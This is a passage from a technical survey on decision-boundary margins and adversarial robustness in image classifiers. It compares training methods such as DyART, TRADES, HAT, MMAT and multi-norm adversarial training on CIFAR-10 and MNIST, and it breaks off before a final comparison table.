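The margin is the distance from an image to the boundary, whereas thickness is the width of the zone beside the boundary where the classifier is unsure. The two are equal if α = 0, β = 1 and x_s is the nearest boundary point, because g then stays between 0 and 1 along the whole line from the image to the boundary.

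In general, boundary thickness and margin can change independently. Suppose a two-class linear classifier has weights (3, 4), and its probability for the first class is the logistic function of its score. The probability gap g reaches 0.75 at a score of about 1.95, and dividing by the length of the weight vector, 5, gives a thickness of 0.39. Doubling the weights and the constant halves the thickness to 0.19 but leaves the margin unchanged. Thickness therefore depends on the classifier's confidence, so a thicker boundary doesn't prove that the margin is wider.

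Mixup is a training method that thickens the boundary. It blends two images and their labels in the same proportions, so that 70% of a cat picture plus 30% of a dog picture gets the label "0.7 cat, 0.3 dog". A network that fits these examples changes its probabilities steadily along the line between the two images instead of jumping somewhere in the middle. If g falls from 1 to −1 at a constant rate, the stretch where it lies between 0 and 0.75 takes up 37.5% of the line. Yang and colleagues prove that a model minimising the mixup loss makes this stretch as thick as possible where it is thinnest. Among the networks they measured on CIFAR-10, those trained with mixup had the thickest boundaries, followed by those with ordinary training and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and then those trained without weight decay.

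Mixup on its own gives almost no protection against a white-box attacker. A CIFAR-10 network trained with it had 96.0% clean accuracy but only 2.0% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255. Noisy mixup, a variant by Yang and colleagues, also blends in images of pure noise with a separate "none" label. It raised PGD accuracy to only 11.7%. Its accuracy against examples transferred from another network rose much more, from 46.3% to 78.0%, so testing only the transfer attack would make it look like a strong defence.

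Among adversarially trained networks, Yang and colleagues found that thickness correlated with robust accuracy but the margin did not. They approximated the margin by the distance along an attack direction and averaged it over images, so a few very wide margins could have raised the average even if many were narrow.

### When widening one margin narrows another

Every update in these methods serves a whole batch of images at once. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, asked what a single update does to each image in the batch. They define the speed of the boundary relative to an image as the rate at which its margin grows, and derive a formula for it:

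speed = ( ∇_θ φ(x̂) · θ′ ) / ‖∇_x φ(x̂)‖_q

Here x̂ is the nearest boundary point and θ′ is the direction in which training is moving the parameters. The numerator is how fast the logit margin at x̂ is rising, and the denominator is how steeply the margin falls with distance. In the MMA example, the logit margin rose by 0.5 and its slope was 0.5 per step, so the boundary moved one step.

Xu and colleagues then ran one step of adversarial training at 8/255 on two partly trained CIFAR-10 networks, one undefended and one already partly robust. Among correctly classified images with margins under 8/255, 28.8% in the first network and 29.4% in the second had a negative speed, meaning the update narrowed their margins, even though the batch used to compute the update included them. They call this conflicting dynamics.

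Their method, DyART (Dynamics-Aware Robust Training), adds a cost for each correctly classified image to the ordinary loss:

h(R) = (1/α) · e^(−αR) if R < r₀, and 0 otherwise

The cost falls as the margin R grows, and it falls fastest when R is small, so the trainer gains more by widening a narrow margin than a wide one. Images with margins above r₀ drop out. To update the parameters, the trainer needs the gradient of h(R), which has the same form as the speed:

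∇_θ h(R) = h′(R) · ∇_θ φ(x̂) / ‖∇_x φ(x̂)‖_q

No second derivatives appear here because the term containing the denominator's derivative, which Elsayed and colleagues had to ignore, is multiplied by the logit margin, which is zero at x̂. Xu and colleagues argue that MMA doesn't follow the margin gradient properly, because its published formula doesn't cover the l-infinity norm and its training treats the scaling factor as a constant.

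Finding x̂ is the expensive part. The FAB attack has to consider the boundary with every other class, which takes one backward pass per class at each iteration. DyART replaces the highest rival score with a smooth version of the maximum:

Φ(x) = z_y(x) − (1/β) · log Σ e^(β·z_k(x)), where the sum runs over k ≠ y

The points where Φ is zero form the soft boundary, and finding the nearest such point takes a single backward pass per iteration. The soft boundary is never further from x than the real one, so the soft margin is a lower bound on the margin. At a soft boundary point, the correct class's logit is still the largest, by at most log(K − 1)/β, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes, that lead is at most 0.44 for β = 5 and 2.2 for β = 1, the value MMA's search uses with the same function.

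DyART reduces the conflict without removing it. On the undefended network, the share of images with margins under 4/255 that lost ground in one step fell from 29.2% with adversarial training to 15.3%. The gains in accuracy are smaller. All the CIFAR-10 models below have the same architecture (WRN-28-10) and no extra training data, and the accuracies under attack come from AutoAttack (in percent):

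| Method | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.65 | 79.08 | 71.24 | 53.20 | 32.94 | 16.12 |
| TRADES | 82.92 | 77.69 | 70.68 | 54.28 | 36.65 | 21.59 |
| MMA | 83.22 | 74.24 | 64.42 | 44.02 | 26.45 | 13.78 |
| DyART | 85.55 | 79.21 | 71.73 | 54.69 | 35.74 | 20.79 |

At 8/255, DyART's accuracy is 1.5 points higher than adversarial training's and 0.4 points higher than TRADES's. Its clean accuracy is 2.6 points higher than TRADES's. TRADES is ahead at the two largest budgets, and MMA trails adversarial training at every budget. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of images, DyART has the best clean accuracy (49.7%) and the best accuracy at 8/255 (18.0%, against 16.5% for adversarial training).

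The exponential weighting may matter less than its central role in the design suggests. With α = 3 and r₀ = 16/255, the settings used for the table, the weight on widening a margin falls only from 1 at the boundary to 0.83 at 16/255. Xu and colleagues also varied α in a network with a different normalisation layer. Setting α to 0, which removes the preference for narrow margins, gave 49.65% robust accuracy at 8/255, against 50.03% with α = 8. Clean accuracy changed more, from 83.85% to 85.64%.

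### Which parts of the methods do the work

DyART differs from the large-margin loss in several ways. Brooks and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these differences by starting with the large-margin loss and adding parts of DyART. They trained VGG-16, a relatively small network, on CIFAR-10 and tested it against l-infinity perturbations of size 8/255. Their version of the large-margin loss considers only the strongest rival class and leaves out the hidden layers.

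Two of the additions need explaining. Burn-in is a period of ordinary training before the margin penalty starts, and "FAB" replaces the one-gradient estimate of the margin with FAB's search. They tested each model with APGD-CE, an improved form of PGD, and with AutoAttack, which includes it. These are the results for the version of each model with the best APGD-CE accuracy, in percent:

| Training | Clean | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
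|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Large-margin loss | 87.35 | 14.29 | 0 |
| + burn-in | 86.44 | 27.64 | 0 |
| + burn-in, exponential cost, λ = 25 | 85.15 | 26.78 | 0 |
| + burn-in, exponential cost, λ = 1000 | 83.60 | 49.26 | 0.13 |
| + FAB | 85.24 | 5.40 | 0 |
| + FAB, soft boundary | 85.26 | 25.70 | 0 |
| DyART | 72.81 | 33.52 | 33.24 |

λ is the weight on the margin penalty. Brooks and colleagues conclude that burn-in and heavier penalties on small margins help, and that an accurate gradient of the margin helps greatly, but that a more accurate estimate of the margin itself doesn't necessarily help.

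The first three conclusions rest on APGD-CE alone. The model with 49.26% accuracy under APGD-CE has 0.13% under AutoAttack, so its margins are not wide. Almost every image has an adversarial example within 8/255, but APGD-CE often failed to find it. This may be because the fixed denominator rewards larger scores, and very large scores can leave an attack without usable gradients. Brooks and colleagues did not test this explanation. For DyART, the two accuracies are nearly equal, as expected if APGD-CE found most of the adversarial examples that exist.

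The exponential penalty also did slightly worse than the original penalty at λ = 25, and it reached 49.26% only when λ was forty times larger. If Brooks and colleagues kept α = 3, the two penalties have almost the same slope for correctly classified images, so the larger λ probably explains most of the improvement.

That leaves the margin gradient, which is the most likely explanation because only DyART uses it and only DyART resists AutoAttack. However, no row in the table adds only the gradient to the simple method. The table also has no adversarially trained VGG-16, so we can't tell whether DyART is worth its 16-point loss of clean accuracy on a network of this size.

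### Against the best models on RobustBench

Xu and colleagues got DyART's strongest CIFAR-10 result by training a WRN-28-10 with added images from a generative model. It reached 93.69% clean accuracy and 63.89% under AutoAttack at 8/255. In 2025, Brooks and colleagues called DyART's performance on RobustBench near state-of-the-art. The most robust RobustBench model in Bunzel's comparison reached 75.28%, which is 11.4 points higher, with almost the same clean accuracy.

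That gap is weak evidence about the training loss, because the two models use different networks and training sets. Training data alone can have a large effect. The same type of network trained with the DyART loss scored 54.69% without the generated images, so adding them raised the score by about 9 points. Replacing adversarial training with DyART on equal data added 1.5 points.

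## What does a wider margin cost, and can it be too wide?

Training for wider margins usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs (clean accuracy). In *Adversarial Training without Hard Labels*, Al-Najjar, Megyeri and Jelasity (2024) trained a mid-sized network, ResNet-18, with several methods under the same settings. Compared with ordinary training on CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 95.11% to 84.96% and raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 0% to 47.17%. On CIFAR-100, it lowered clean accuracy from 76.49% to 56.41% and raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 22.49%.

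### Two kinds of error

TRADES separates the images a classifier gets wrong without any attack from those it gets right but that lie too close to the boundary. As shares of all inputs, these are the natural error and the boundary error:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raises the natural error of an ordinary ResNet-18 from 4.89% to 15.04% and lowers its boundary error from 95.11% to 37.79% or more. *Improving Adversarial Robustness* notes in its survey of training methods that neither error changes smoothly with the model's parameters, so TRADES minimises an upper bound on each.

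The most accurate rule and the most robust rule can differ even when the data distribution is known exactly. Suppose 45% of inputs sit at position 0 on a line and belong to class A, 10% sit at 1 and belong to class B, and 45% sit at 2 and belong to class A. The attacker can move an input by up to 1.2. A rule that predicts B between 0.5 and 1.5 and A elsewhere has no natural error, but every input is within 0.5 of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A rule that always predicts A has a natural error of 10%, no boundary error and a robust error of 10%. No rule can have both zero natural error and a robust error of 10%, because predicting B at 1 puts every class A input within the attacker's reach of a wrong prediction.

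The conflict depends on the budget. If the attacker can move inputs by only 0.4, the first rule has neither kind of error. More generally, if a classifier labels two inputs of different classes correctly, their margins can't add up to more than the distance between them:

R(x₁) + R(x₂) ≤ ‖x₁ − x₂‖

A classifier can label two inputs of different classes correctly, each with a margin of ε, only if they are at least 2ε apart. If they were closer, some point on the line between them would lie inside both margins and would need two labels. When inputs of different classes are always more than 2ε apart, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest known input gives every known input a margin above ε.

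Protecting against a budget of 8/255 requires photographs of different objects to differ by more than 16 steps in at least one of their 3,072 values, and they almost always do. So the geometry of the images doesn't force a network to lose 10 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the loss must come largely from how networks learn a boundary from a limited number of examples.

### Margins that are wider than they need to be

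Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, argue that part of the accuracy loss is avoidable. They find that adversarial training pushes the boundary further away than necessary along certain adversarial directions, which hurts accuracy. Reducing this excess distance need not reduce the margin, which is the distance to the nearest point on the boundary. For example, if the boundary is 9/255 from an image in the nearest direction and 25/255 in another, moving it in to 14/255 in that second direction leaves the margin at 9/255 and may return some space to a neighbouring class.

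Helper-based adversarial training (HAT) adds deliberately mislabelled examples. The trainer finds an adversarial example for an image, then doubles the perturbation to get a second point, called the helper. It labels the helper with the wrong class that an ordinarily trained network predicts under the attack. With a budget of 8/255, training uses the correct label at 8/255 and the wrong one at 16/255, which encourages the network to put its decision boundary between the two.

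Liang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training*, blame the uniform budget. An image 3/255 from the boundary, attacked with 8/255, ends up well inside the region of another class, and training then has to drag the boundary past it. Their method, MMAT, gives each image its own budget:

1. An adversarially trained network estimates how far each training image is from its boundary, using the DeepFool attack.
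2. Images that this network gets wrong receive no perturbation.
3. The nearest 40% of the remaining images receive a budget equal to the largest margin in that group, the next 30% receive their group's average margin, and the furthest 30% receive their group's smallest margin.

In practice, MMAT skips the distance estimates and sorts images into three groups by their largest logit, with cut-offs at 2 and 6. The groups' attack budgets are 5/255, 10/255 and 15/255, so the images furthest from the boundary face attacks nearly twice as strong as in standard adversarial training. On unaltered images, MMAT also trains the network to match the logits of a "teacher", a second network adversarially trained at 6/255. This smaller budget keeps the teacher's boundary closer to that of an ordinary network.

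Both sets of experiments below used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with AutoAttack at 8/255 (in percent):

| Method | Clean, Liang and colleagues | AutoAttack, Liang and colleagues | Clean, Al-Najjar and colleagues | AutoAttack, Al-Najjar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | – | 95.11 | 0 |
| Adversarial training | 83.50 | 47.67 | 84.96 | 47.17 |
| TRADES | 81.57 | 48.33 | 84.09 | 50.26 |
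| HAT | 85.95 | 47.28 | 85.45 | 49.68 |
| MMAT | 85.32 | 48.49 | – | – |

In one set of experiments, HAT's clean accuracy is 2.5 points higher than adversarial training's, but its accuracy under attack is 0.4 points lower. In the other set, HAT is 0.5 points higher on clean accuracy and 2.5 points higher under attack. MMAT gains 1.8 points of clean accuracy and 0.8 points under attack. The training recipe matters about as much as the method, since TRADES gains 2.5 points of clean accuracy and 1.9 points under attack when trained with one laboratory's settings instead of the other's.

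These gains are small next to the 10 points that adversarial training lost in Al-Najjar and colleagues' experiments. Either excess margin explains only a small part of the loss, or neither method removes much of the excess. Liang and colleagues also claim state-of-the-art robustness for MMAT on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. MMAT has the best accuracy of the methods they compared under 20-step PGD (62.20%), but under AutoAttack, a stronger attack, it reaches 52.13% and TRADES reaches 53.44%. MMAT still has higher clean accuracy on SVHN than TRADES, at 93.45% against 91.25%.

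Helper examples may also offset the clean accuracy lost when preventing overfitting. When adversarial training runs too long, robust accuracy on new images starts to fall, and the usual remedies reduce clean accuracy further. Hameed and Buesser (2022), in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, generate helper examples during the attack with minimal extra computation. They report that adding these examples to existing remedies raises clean accuracy without lowering robust accuracy.

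### Which images should get the wider margins?

Researchers disagree about how to treat images near the decision boundary. Some methods, such as GAIRAT and MAIL, give them more weight in training. MMA and HAT do the opposite, on the grounds that training hard on these images distorts the boundary.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, singled out the CIFAR-10 training images that the network classified correctly but that a perturbation of only 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual budget, could make it misclassify. Weakening or removing the perturbations of these images during training had almost no effect on the network's robustness, and a suitable reduction raised clean accuracy. Weakening the perturbations of all the other images reduced robustness sharply.

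Liang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Raising the budget of their nearest group from 3/255 to 7/255 moved accuracy under 20-step PGD only from 55.16% to 55.69%. Changing the boundary between groups had a much larger effect. Raising the first logit cut-off from 2 to 4 put more images into the low-budget group, which raised clean accuracy from 85.32% to 87.71% and lowered PGD accuracy from 55.58% to 52.13%. A trainer can apparently use a smaller budget for the most fragile images with little loss of robustness, but the loss grows once the smaller budget also covers images that the network could have learned to protect.

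Wang and colleagues built a method, RAAT, on this finding. RAAT also trains the network so that its output on a blend of two adversarial images matches the same blend of its outputs on the two unaltered images. On a ResNet-18, RAAT reached 83.69% clean accuracy and 47.94% under AutoAttack, compared with 82.92% and 46.74% for adversarial training. On the larger WRN-28-10, the clean accuracies were almost identical (87.54% and 87.49%), and RAAT was 0.8 points more accurate under attack.

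Their ranking of methods needs care because it averages clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, RAAT scores 42.09, HAT 41.47, MMA 39.50 and GAIRAT 37.99. Al-Najjar and colleagues' undefended ResNet-18, with 76.49% clean accuracy and 0% under attack, would score 38.25 and rank above GAIRAT.

### The minimum margin and the average margin

Another explanation of the trade-off, proposed in 2019, is that ordinary training reaches high accuracy by widening the minimum margin, the narrowest one in the training set, but shrinks the average margin in the process, which makes the network fragile. The same work proposed adding a penalty that encourages a larger average margin.

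Maximizing the minimum margin can conflict with maximizing the average margin. Suppose nine-tenths of class A lie at (3, 0) and the rest at (0, 1), class B is the mirror image at (−3, 0) and (0, −1), and the boundary is a straight line through the origin. The line with the largest minimum margin is perpendicular to the direction (1, 3) and gives every point an l2 margin of 0.95. A line perpendicular to (0.8, 0.6) gives most points a margin of 2.4 and the others 0.6, an average of 2.22. If an attacker can move each point by an l2 distance of up to 1, the first line protects no points and the second protects 90%. If the attacker's budget is 0.8, the first line protects every point and the second still protects 90%. Which line is more robust therefore depends on the budget, and neither the minimum nor the average margin is enough to decide it.

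Later evidence supports the part of the claim about the average. Liang and colleagues report that an ordinarily trained network's average margin falls throughout training, until many training and test images lie close to the boundary. Under adversarial training, the decline starts later and is milder. The average is still a poor target, because Yang and colleagues found no correlation between average margin and robust accuracy among adversarially trained networks. The part about the minimum is harder to check, because the minimum over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images depends on a single image, and an attack can only give an upper bound on that image's margin.

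Another part of the 2019 claim, that the trade-off is intrinsic to current training, has held up less well. When Xu and colleagues added generated images to DyART's training set, accuracy under attack improved mainly because natural error fell from 14.45% to 6.31%. Boundary error fell only slightly, from 30.86% to 29.80%. More data therefore recovered most of the lost clean accuracy without reducing robustness.

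Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in theory, using a simplified problem in which each class is a Gaussian cloud in d dimensions. The gap between the lower bounds on ordinary and robust error grows with d, but a number of unlabelled examples proportional to √d is enough to close it. Real images are not Gaussian clouds, so the theorem makes the data explanation plausible but doesn't prove it for photographs.

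### When a wide margin ignores a real change

So far, widening the margin has lowered accuracy on unaltered images. A margin is also too wide if it extends past the point where the correct label changes. In the example on the line, the rule that always answers "A" has an unlimited margin at 0. If an attacker moves an input from 0 to 1, it becomes a real member of class B, but the classifier still answers "A".

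Attacks that exploit this are called invariance attacks, and Jacobsen and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2019. An invariance attack alters an input so that a person's answer changes but the model's stays the same, which is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. The wide margin itself causes the error, since a model with a narrower margin might have changed its answer too.

The danger of too wide a margin is easy to see with handwritten digits, because researchers have tested MNIST models at very large budgets. Pixel values run from 0 (background) to 1 (ink). With an l-infinity budget of 0.4, an attacker can darken background pixels to 0.4 and fade ink to 0.6. The attacker can then add a visible bar to the top of a 1, so that many people would read it as a 7. A model with a margin above 0.4 at the original image must still call it a 1. At a budget of 0.5, the attacker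 can turn any digit into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can correctly label two images of different classes and have margins above 0.5 at both.

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits within the distance at which defended models keep their answers, and asked people to label them. People gave some of the altered digits a new label, while the models kept the old one. Some of these models had certificates that were mathematically correct but guaranteed the wrong answer for these digits.

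Robust accuracy misses such errors because the standard calculation assumes that the original label stays correct everywhere within the budget. A model that ignores the bar on the 7 is counted as having resisted an attack. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10 the assumption is much safer, since a change of 8 steps in 255 rarely alters what a photograph shows. However, a network trained at 8/255 may keep the same prediction much further out in some directions, and invariance errors on photographs could appear in these excess margins, which HAT tries to reduce.

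### How much accuracy the best models still give up

The accuracy gap has narrowed for the strongest models. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison has 93.6% clean accuracy, only 1.5 points below the ordinary ResNet-18's 95.11%. But it is a far larger network, and an ordinary network of its size would probably do better than the ResNet-18. Trainers can also still trade one kind of accuracy for the other. Al-Najjar and colleagues varied how strongly a ResNet-18 follows an ordinarily trained teacher. Going from the weakest setting to a middle one raised clean accuracy from 81.12% to 86.33% and lowered accuracy under AutoAttack only from 50.90% to 50.56%. Going on to the strongest setting added 1.4 points of clean accuracy but lowered accuracy under attack by 1.6 points. Because the trade-off was much steeper in the second step, a single pair of figures gives little indication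 of how steep it is.

Wang (2026) attributes the trade-off to the network's last layer in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, a single-author preprint from June. That layer normally scores each class with a weighted sum of the image's features, the numbers that the earlier layers compute. Wang argues that these sums react strongly to small changes in the features, which helps to separate similar classes but also helps an attacker. Wang proposes instead choosing the class whose prototype, a typical feature vector for that class, is nearest in l2 distance.

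Wang froze several published robust networks and fine-tuned only this new final stage. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell by 1.1 to 2.5 points across four networks, and robust accuracy rose by 1.6 to 5.6 points. The strongest network's clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%, and its robust accuracy rose from 74.1% to 76.4%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy hardly changed, and robust accuracy rose by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

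The explanation is less secure than the numbers suggest. For features z and a class prototype w_k,

−‖z − w_k‖² = −‖z‖² + 2·z·w_k − ‖w_k‖²

The first term on the right is the same for every class, so choosing the nearest prototype is the same as choosing the highest weighted sum, with weights 2w_k and a constant of −‖w_k‖². With fixed prototypes, both rules draw flat boundaries between classes in feature space, so using distance can't by itself make the boundary more robust. This is consistent with Wang's ImageNet tests, where a plain nearest-prototype rule lowered clean accuracy from 78.5% to 76.5% and robust accuracy from 58.3% to 55.1%.

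The full method does better because it combines fixed prototypes with others computed from the batch of images being classified. An image's predicted label and margin can therefore depend on which other images are in the batch. Wang acknowledges that this design makes gradients unreliable, and measures robustness with a custom protocol that attacks two substitute versions of the model and also runs Square Attack. The gains of 1.6 to 5.6 points depend on that protocol having found the worst case.

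### The cost of training

Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training because it runs an attack on every batch. With 10 PGD steps, each batch needs ten forward and backward passes to produce the altered images and one more to update the parameters, while ordinary training needs only the last. Al-Najjar and colleagues estimate that a robust network takes about ten times as much computation to train as a regular one, and Liang and colleagues cite a range of 3 to 30 times.

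Methods that aim for better margins often add to this computation. MMAT needs an adversarially trained teacher before the main training starts, which roughly doubles the computation. Sorting images by their largest logit avoids the extra passes needed to estimate margins, but may rank some images wrongly. HAT's teacher is an ordinary network that adds only about a tenth to the computation, although the helper examples also need some. RAAT attacks two differently cropped or flipped copies of each image, and its developers describe the computation required as a remaining problem for adversarial training in general. Wang's replacement for the last layer takes much less computation to train because the rest of the network stays frozen, but it starts from an adversarially trained network.

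## Does a margin against one type of perturbation protect against others?

A margin in one norm guarantees some margin in every other norm, but for photographs the guaranteed margin is usually too small to matter. A decision boundary can be far from an image in l-infinity but close to it in l1.

### One boundary, several distances

The linear classifier from the earlier example, with weights (3, 4) and a logit margin of 10, has an l2 margin of 2 and an l-infinity margin of about 1.43. Its l1 margin is 2.5. The l1 norm adds up the absolute changes to the inputs, so the smallest attack that reaches the decision boundary changes only the input with the larger weight, where each unit of change lowers the score by 4.

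For any linear classifier with weight vector w, the rule is

R_p(x) = |φ(x)| / ‖w‖_q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1

The l-infinity margin divides the score by the sum of the absolute weights, and the l1 margin divides it by the largest one.

With two inputs, a classifier's l1, l2 and l-infinity margins are similar, but with 3,072 inputs, as in a CIFAR-10 image, they can be very different. Suppose two linear classifiers both have a logit margin of 1 and a weight vector of length 1, so both have an l2 margin of 1. If one puts all its weight on a single input, its l-infinity and l1 margins are also 1. If the other spreads its weight evenly, each weight is about 0.018 and they add up to 55.4. The second classifier's l-infinity margin is only 0.018, or 4.6/255, but its l1 margin is 55.4. Spreading the weight evenly therefore gives more protection against large changes to a few pixels but less against small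 changes to all of them.

### What one margin guarantees in another norm

For other classifiers there is no such formula, but the norms themselves limit how far the margins can differ. If δ is a change to an image with d values, then

‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ‖δ‖_2 ≤ √d · ‖δ‖_∞

For CIFAR-10, √d is 55.4, so an l2 margin of 0.5 guarantees an l-infinity margin of only 0.5/55.4, or about 2.3/255. Guaranteeing robustness at the usual l-infinity budget of 8/255 would take an l2 margin of about 1.74, three and a half times the l2 budget on RobustBench.

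The most common l1 budget on CIFAR-10 is 12. It lets an attacker switch 12 of the 3,072 values from black to full brightness, or change every value by about one step. The table gives the margins that each of the three usual budgets guarantees in the other norms:

| Known margin | Guaranteed in l-infinity | Guaranteed in l2 | Guaranteed in l1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 in l-infinity | 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
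| 0.5 in l2 | 2.3/255 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 12 in l1 | 1.0/255 | 0.22 | 12 |

None of the margins in the table is large enough to cover the usual perturbation budget in another norm. The l-infinity margin gives the weakest protection across norms, because an l2 or l1 attacker can put the whole change into a single input value.

Trained networks can do much better than these guarantees. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, Croce and Hein (2021) trained a ResNet-18 only against l-infinity attacks of size 8/255. Its accuracy was 48.1% under those attacks and 59.7% under l2 attacks of size 0.5, which is sixteen times the guaranteed distance, but only 6.3% under l1 attacks of size 12.

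Two margins together guarantee more than either does alone. Suppose an image has a margin of 8/255 in l-infinity and 12 in l1. A change that fools the classifier must exceed both limits. The shortest such change in l2 moves one value by 8/255 and spreads the rest of the 12 evenly over the other 3,071 values, which gives a length of about 0.22. For a linear classifier the guarantee is much better, because ‖w‖_2² is never larger than ‖w‖_1 · ‖w‖_∞. It follows that

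R_2 ≥ √(R_1 · R_∞) = √(12 × 8/255) ≈ 0.61

which covers the usual l2 budget of 0.5. (Croce and Hein print 0.6178, slightly more than their own formula gives.)

One experiment tested whether real networks follow the linear rule by training them with several pairs of budgets, from 16/255 and 6 to 4/255 and 24. Every pair has the same product, so the linear rule predicts the same l2 margin for all of them, whereas the guarantee that holds for any classifier ranges from 0.13 to 0.44 across the pairs. The networks' accuracy under l2 attacks was nearly the same for every pair, as the linear rule predicts.

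### When two margins conflict

On some tasks, no classifier can have wide margins in two norms at once. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove this for an artificial task with two equally likely labels, y = +1 and y = −1. Every input has one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature x₀ equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. Each weak feature is random noise with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d.

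When α = 2 and d = 10,000, η = 0.02. A single weak feature barely predicts the label, but the sum of all 10,000 has a mean of 200y and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time. The l-infinity attacker's budget is 2η = 0.04 and the l1 attacker's is 2.

The l1 attacker can barely affect a classifier that uses only the sum, because it can move the sum by just 2. The l-infinity attacker can move every weak feature by 0.04 and so shift the sum by 400, which turns a typical +200 into −200 and cuts accuracy to 2.3%. If a classifier uses only the strong feature, the l-infinity attacker can't reverse the sign of x₀ with changes of 0.04, but the l1 attacker can use its whole budget to move x₀ from +1 to −1.

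A cleverer classifier could combine both kinds of feature, but the theorem rules out any real gain from that. For every classifier, the average of the two robust error rates is at least 50%, which is what a classifier that always answers +1 achieves. The proof compares two specific attacks:

1. The l-infinity attacker shifts every weak feature by −2yη. An input with label +1 now has the strong feature of a +1 input and the weak features of a −1 input.
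2. The l1 attacker reverses the strong feature. An input with label −1 now also has the strong feature of a +1 input and the weak features of a −1 input.
3. These altered inputs have exactly the same distribution but opposite correct labels. If the classifier answers +1 on 70% of them, it is right on 70% of those from the l-infinity attacker and wrong on 70% of those from the l1 attacker.
4. The same argument applies with the labels swapped, so the classifier's accuracies under the two attacks add up to exactly 100%. Stronger attacks can only lower the total.

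Tramèr and Boneh call such pairs mutually exclusive perturbations. They prove a similar result, with a slightly weaker bound, for l-infinity changes and small rotations or shifts. If the features form a grid, a rotation can hide the strong feature among the weak ones, so a classifier that relies on the strong feature's position fails.

The conflict depends on the budgets. If the l-infinity budget in the example were 0.01 instead of 0.04, the attacker could only lower a typical sum from 200 to 100. The classifier that uses the sum would then keep about 84% accuracy against l-infinity attacks and nearly all its accuracy against l1 attacks. The theorem therefore proves only that a conflict can exist. Experiments are needed to find out whether photographs have one at the usual budgets.

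### The gap on real images

Tramèr and Boneh trained wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 against l-infinity attacks at 4/255, l1 attacks at 2000/255 (about 7.8), or both. To train on both, they ran the two attacks on each image. The "average" strategy trains on both altered images, and the "maximum" strategy trains only on the one with the higher loss. Union accuracy counts an image only if it survives every type of attack (all figures in percent):

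| Trained against | Clean | l-infinity | l1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| l1 | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| Both, average | 91.1 | 64.1 | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| Both, maximum | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

If there were no conflict, one model could match both specialists and reach a union accuracy of 66.2%. The maximum strategy falls 5 points short, so there is a conflict on these photographs, but it is far milder than in the artificial task. The models trained on both types reached 100% accuracy on their training images, so the shortfall appears only on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks memorise more because they fail to find features that resist both attacks.

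The results on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, were worse. Models trained against a single type of attack had 91.1% accuracy against l-infinity attacks with a budget of 0.3, 78.5% against l1 attacks with a budget of 10, and 71.8% against l2 attacks with a budget of 2. The best model trained against all three had a union accuracy of only 52.4%.

A wide l-infinity margin does not guarantee a wide l2 margin, partly because of how a network can widen its l-infinity margin on digits. Most MNIST pixels are pure black or white, so the l-infinity network learned filters that ignore any pixel value below 0.3, which cancels most changes within the budget. An l2 attacker can push a few pixels past that threshold, but the filters' gradient is zero below it, so PGD has no direction to follow. The network kept 78.1% accuracy under l2 PGD but only 14.0% under an l2 attack that uses only predicted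 labels. Its l2 margins were narrow, and PGD had missed most of the adversarial examples.

### Training against several norms

Later methods try to get closer to the specialists, or to do so with less computation. The average and maximum strategies each run one attack per norm, so with three norms they take about three times as long as ordinary adversarial training.

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) introduces multi steepest descent (MSD), which merges the attacks into one. At every step, the trainer computes the gradient once and tries three moves from the current point. The l-infinity move changes every value by the same amount, the l2 move follows the gradient itself, and the l1 move changes only the values with the largest gradients. The trainer projects each result back into that norm's budget and continues from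 the one with the highest loss. MSD can therefore switch norms partway through, which three separate attacks can't do.

Croce and Hein's extreme-norm adversarial training (E-AT) is based on their geometric analysis. If wide l1 and l-infinity margins also produce a wide enough l2 margin, training doesn't need l2 attacks. E-AT runs only one attack per batch, either l1 or l-infinity, and more often picks the norm with the higher recent error. An epoch took 160 seconds on their hardware, compared with 151 for l-infinity training alone, 306 for MSD and 466 for the maximum strategy.

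Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, start from the observation that a network loses its l-infinity robustness quickly when it trains on l1 examples. Their method has three parts:

- It finds the two norms whose budgets cover the largest volumes, which are l-infinity and l1 at the usual budgets, and trains on whichever of the two gives the higher loss.
- It penalises the KL divergence between the network's outputs on the two altered versions of an image, but only if the network classifies the l-infinity version correctly. This pushes the l1 output towards an answer that is already right.
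- It adds part of the update that ordinary training would make, layer by layer, wherever that update points in a similar direction to the adversarial one.

The table compares these methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. The perturbation budgets are 8/255 in l-infinity, 0.5 in l2 and 12 in l1. The figures are percentages, and all except RAMP's come from Croce and Hein.

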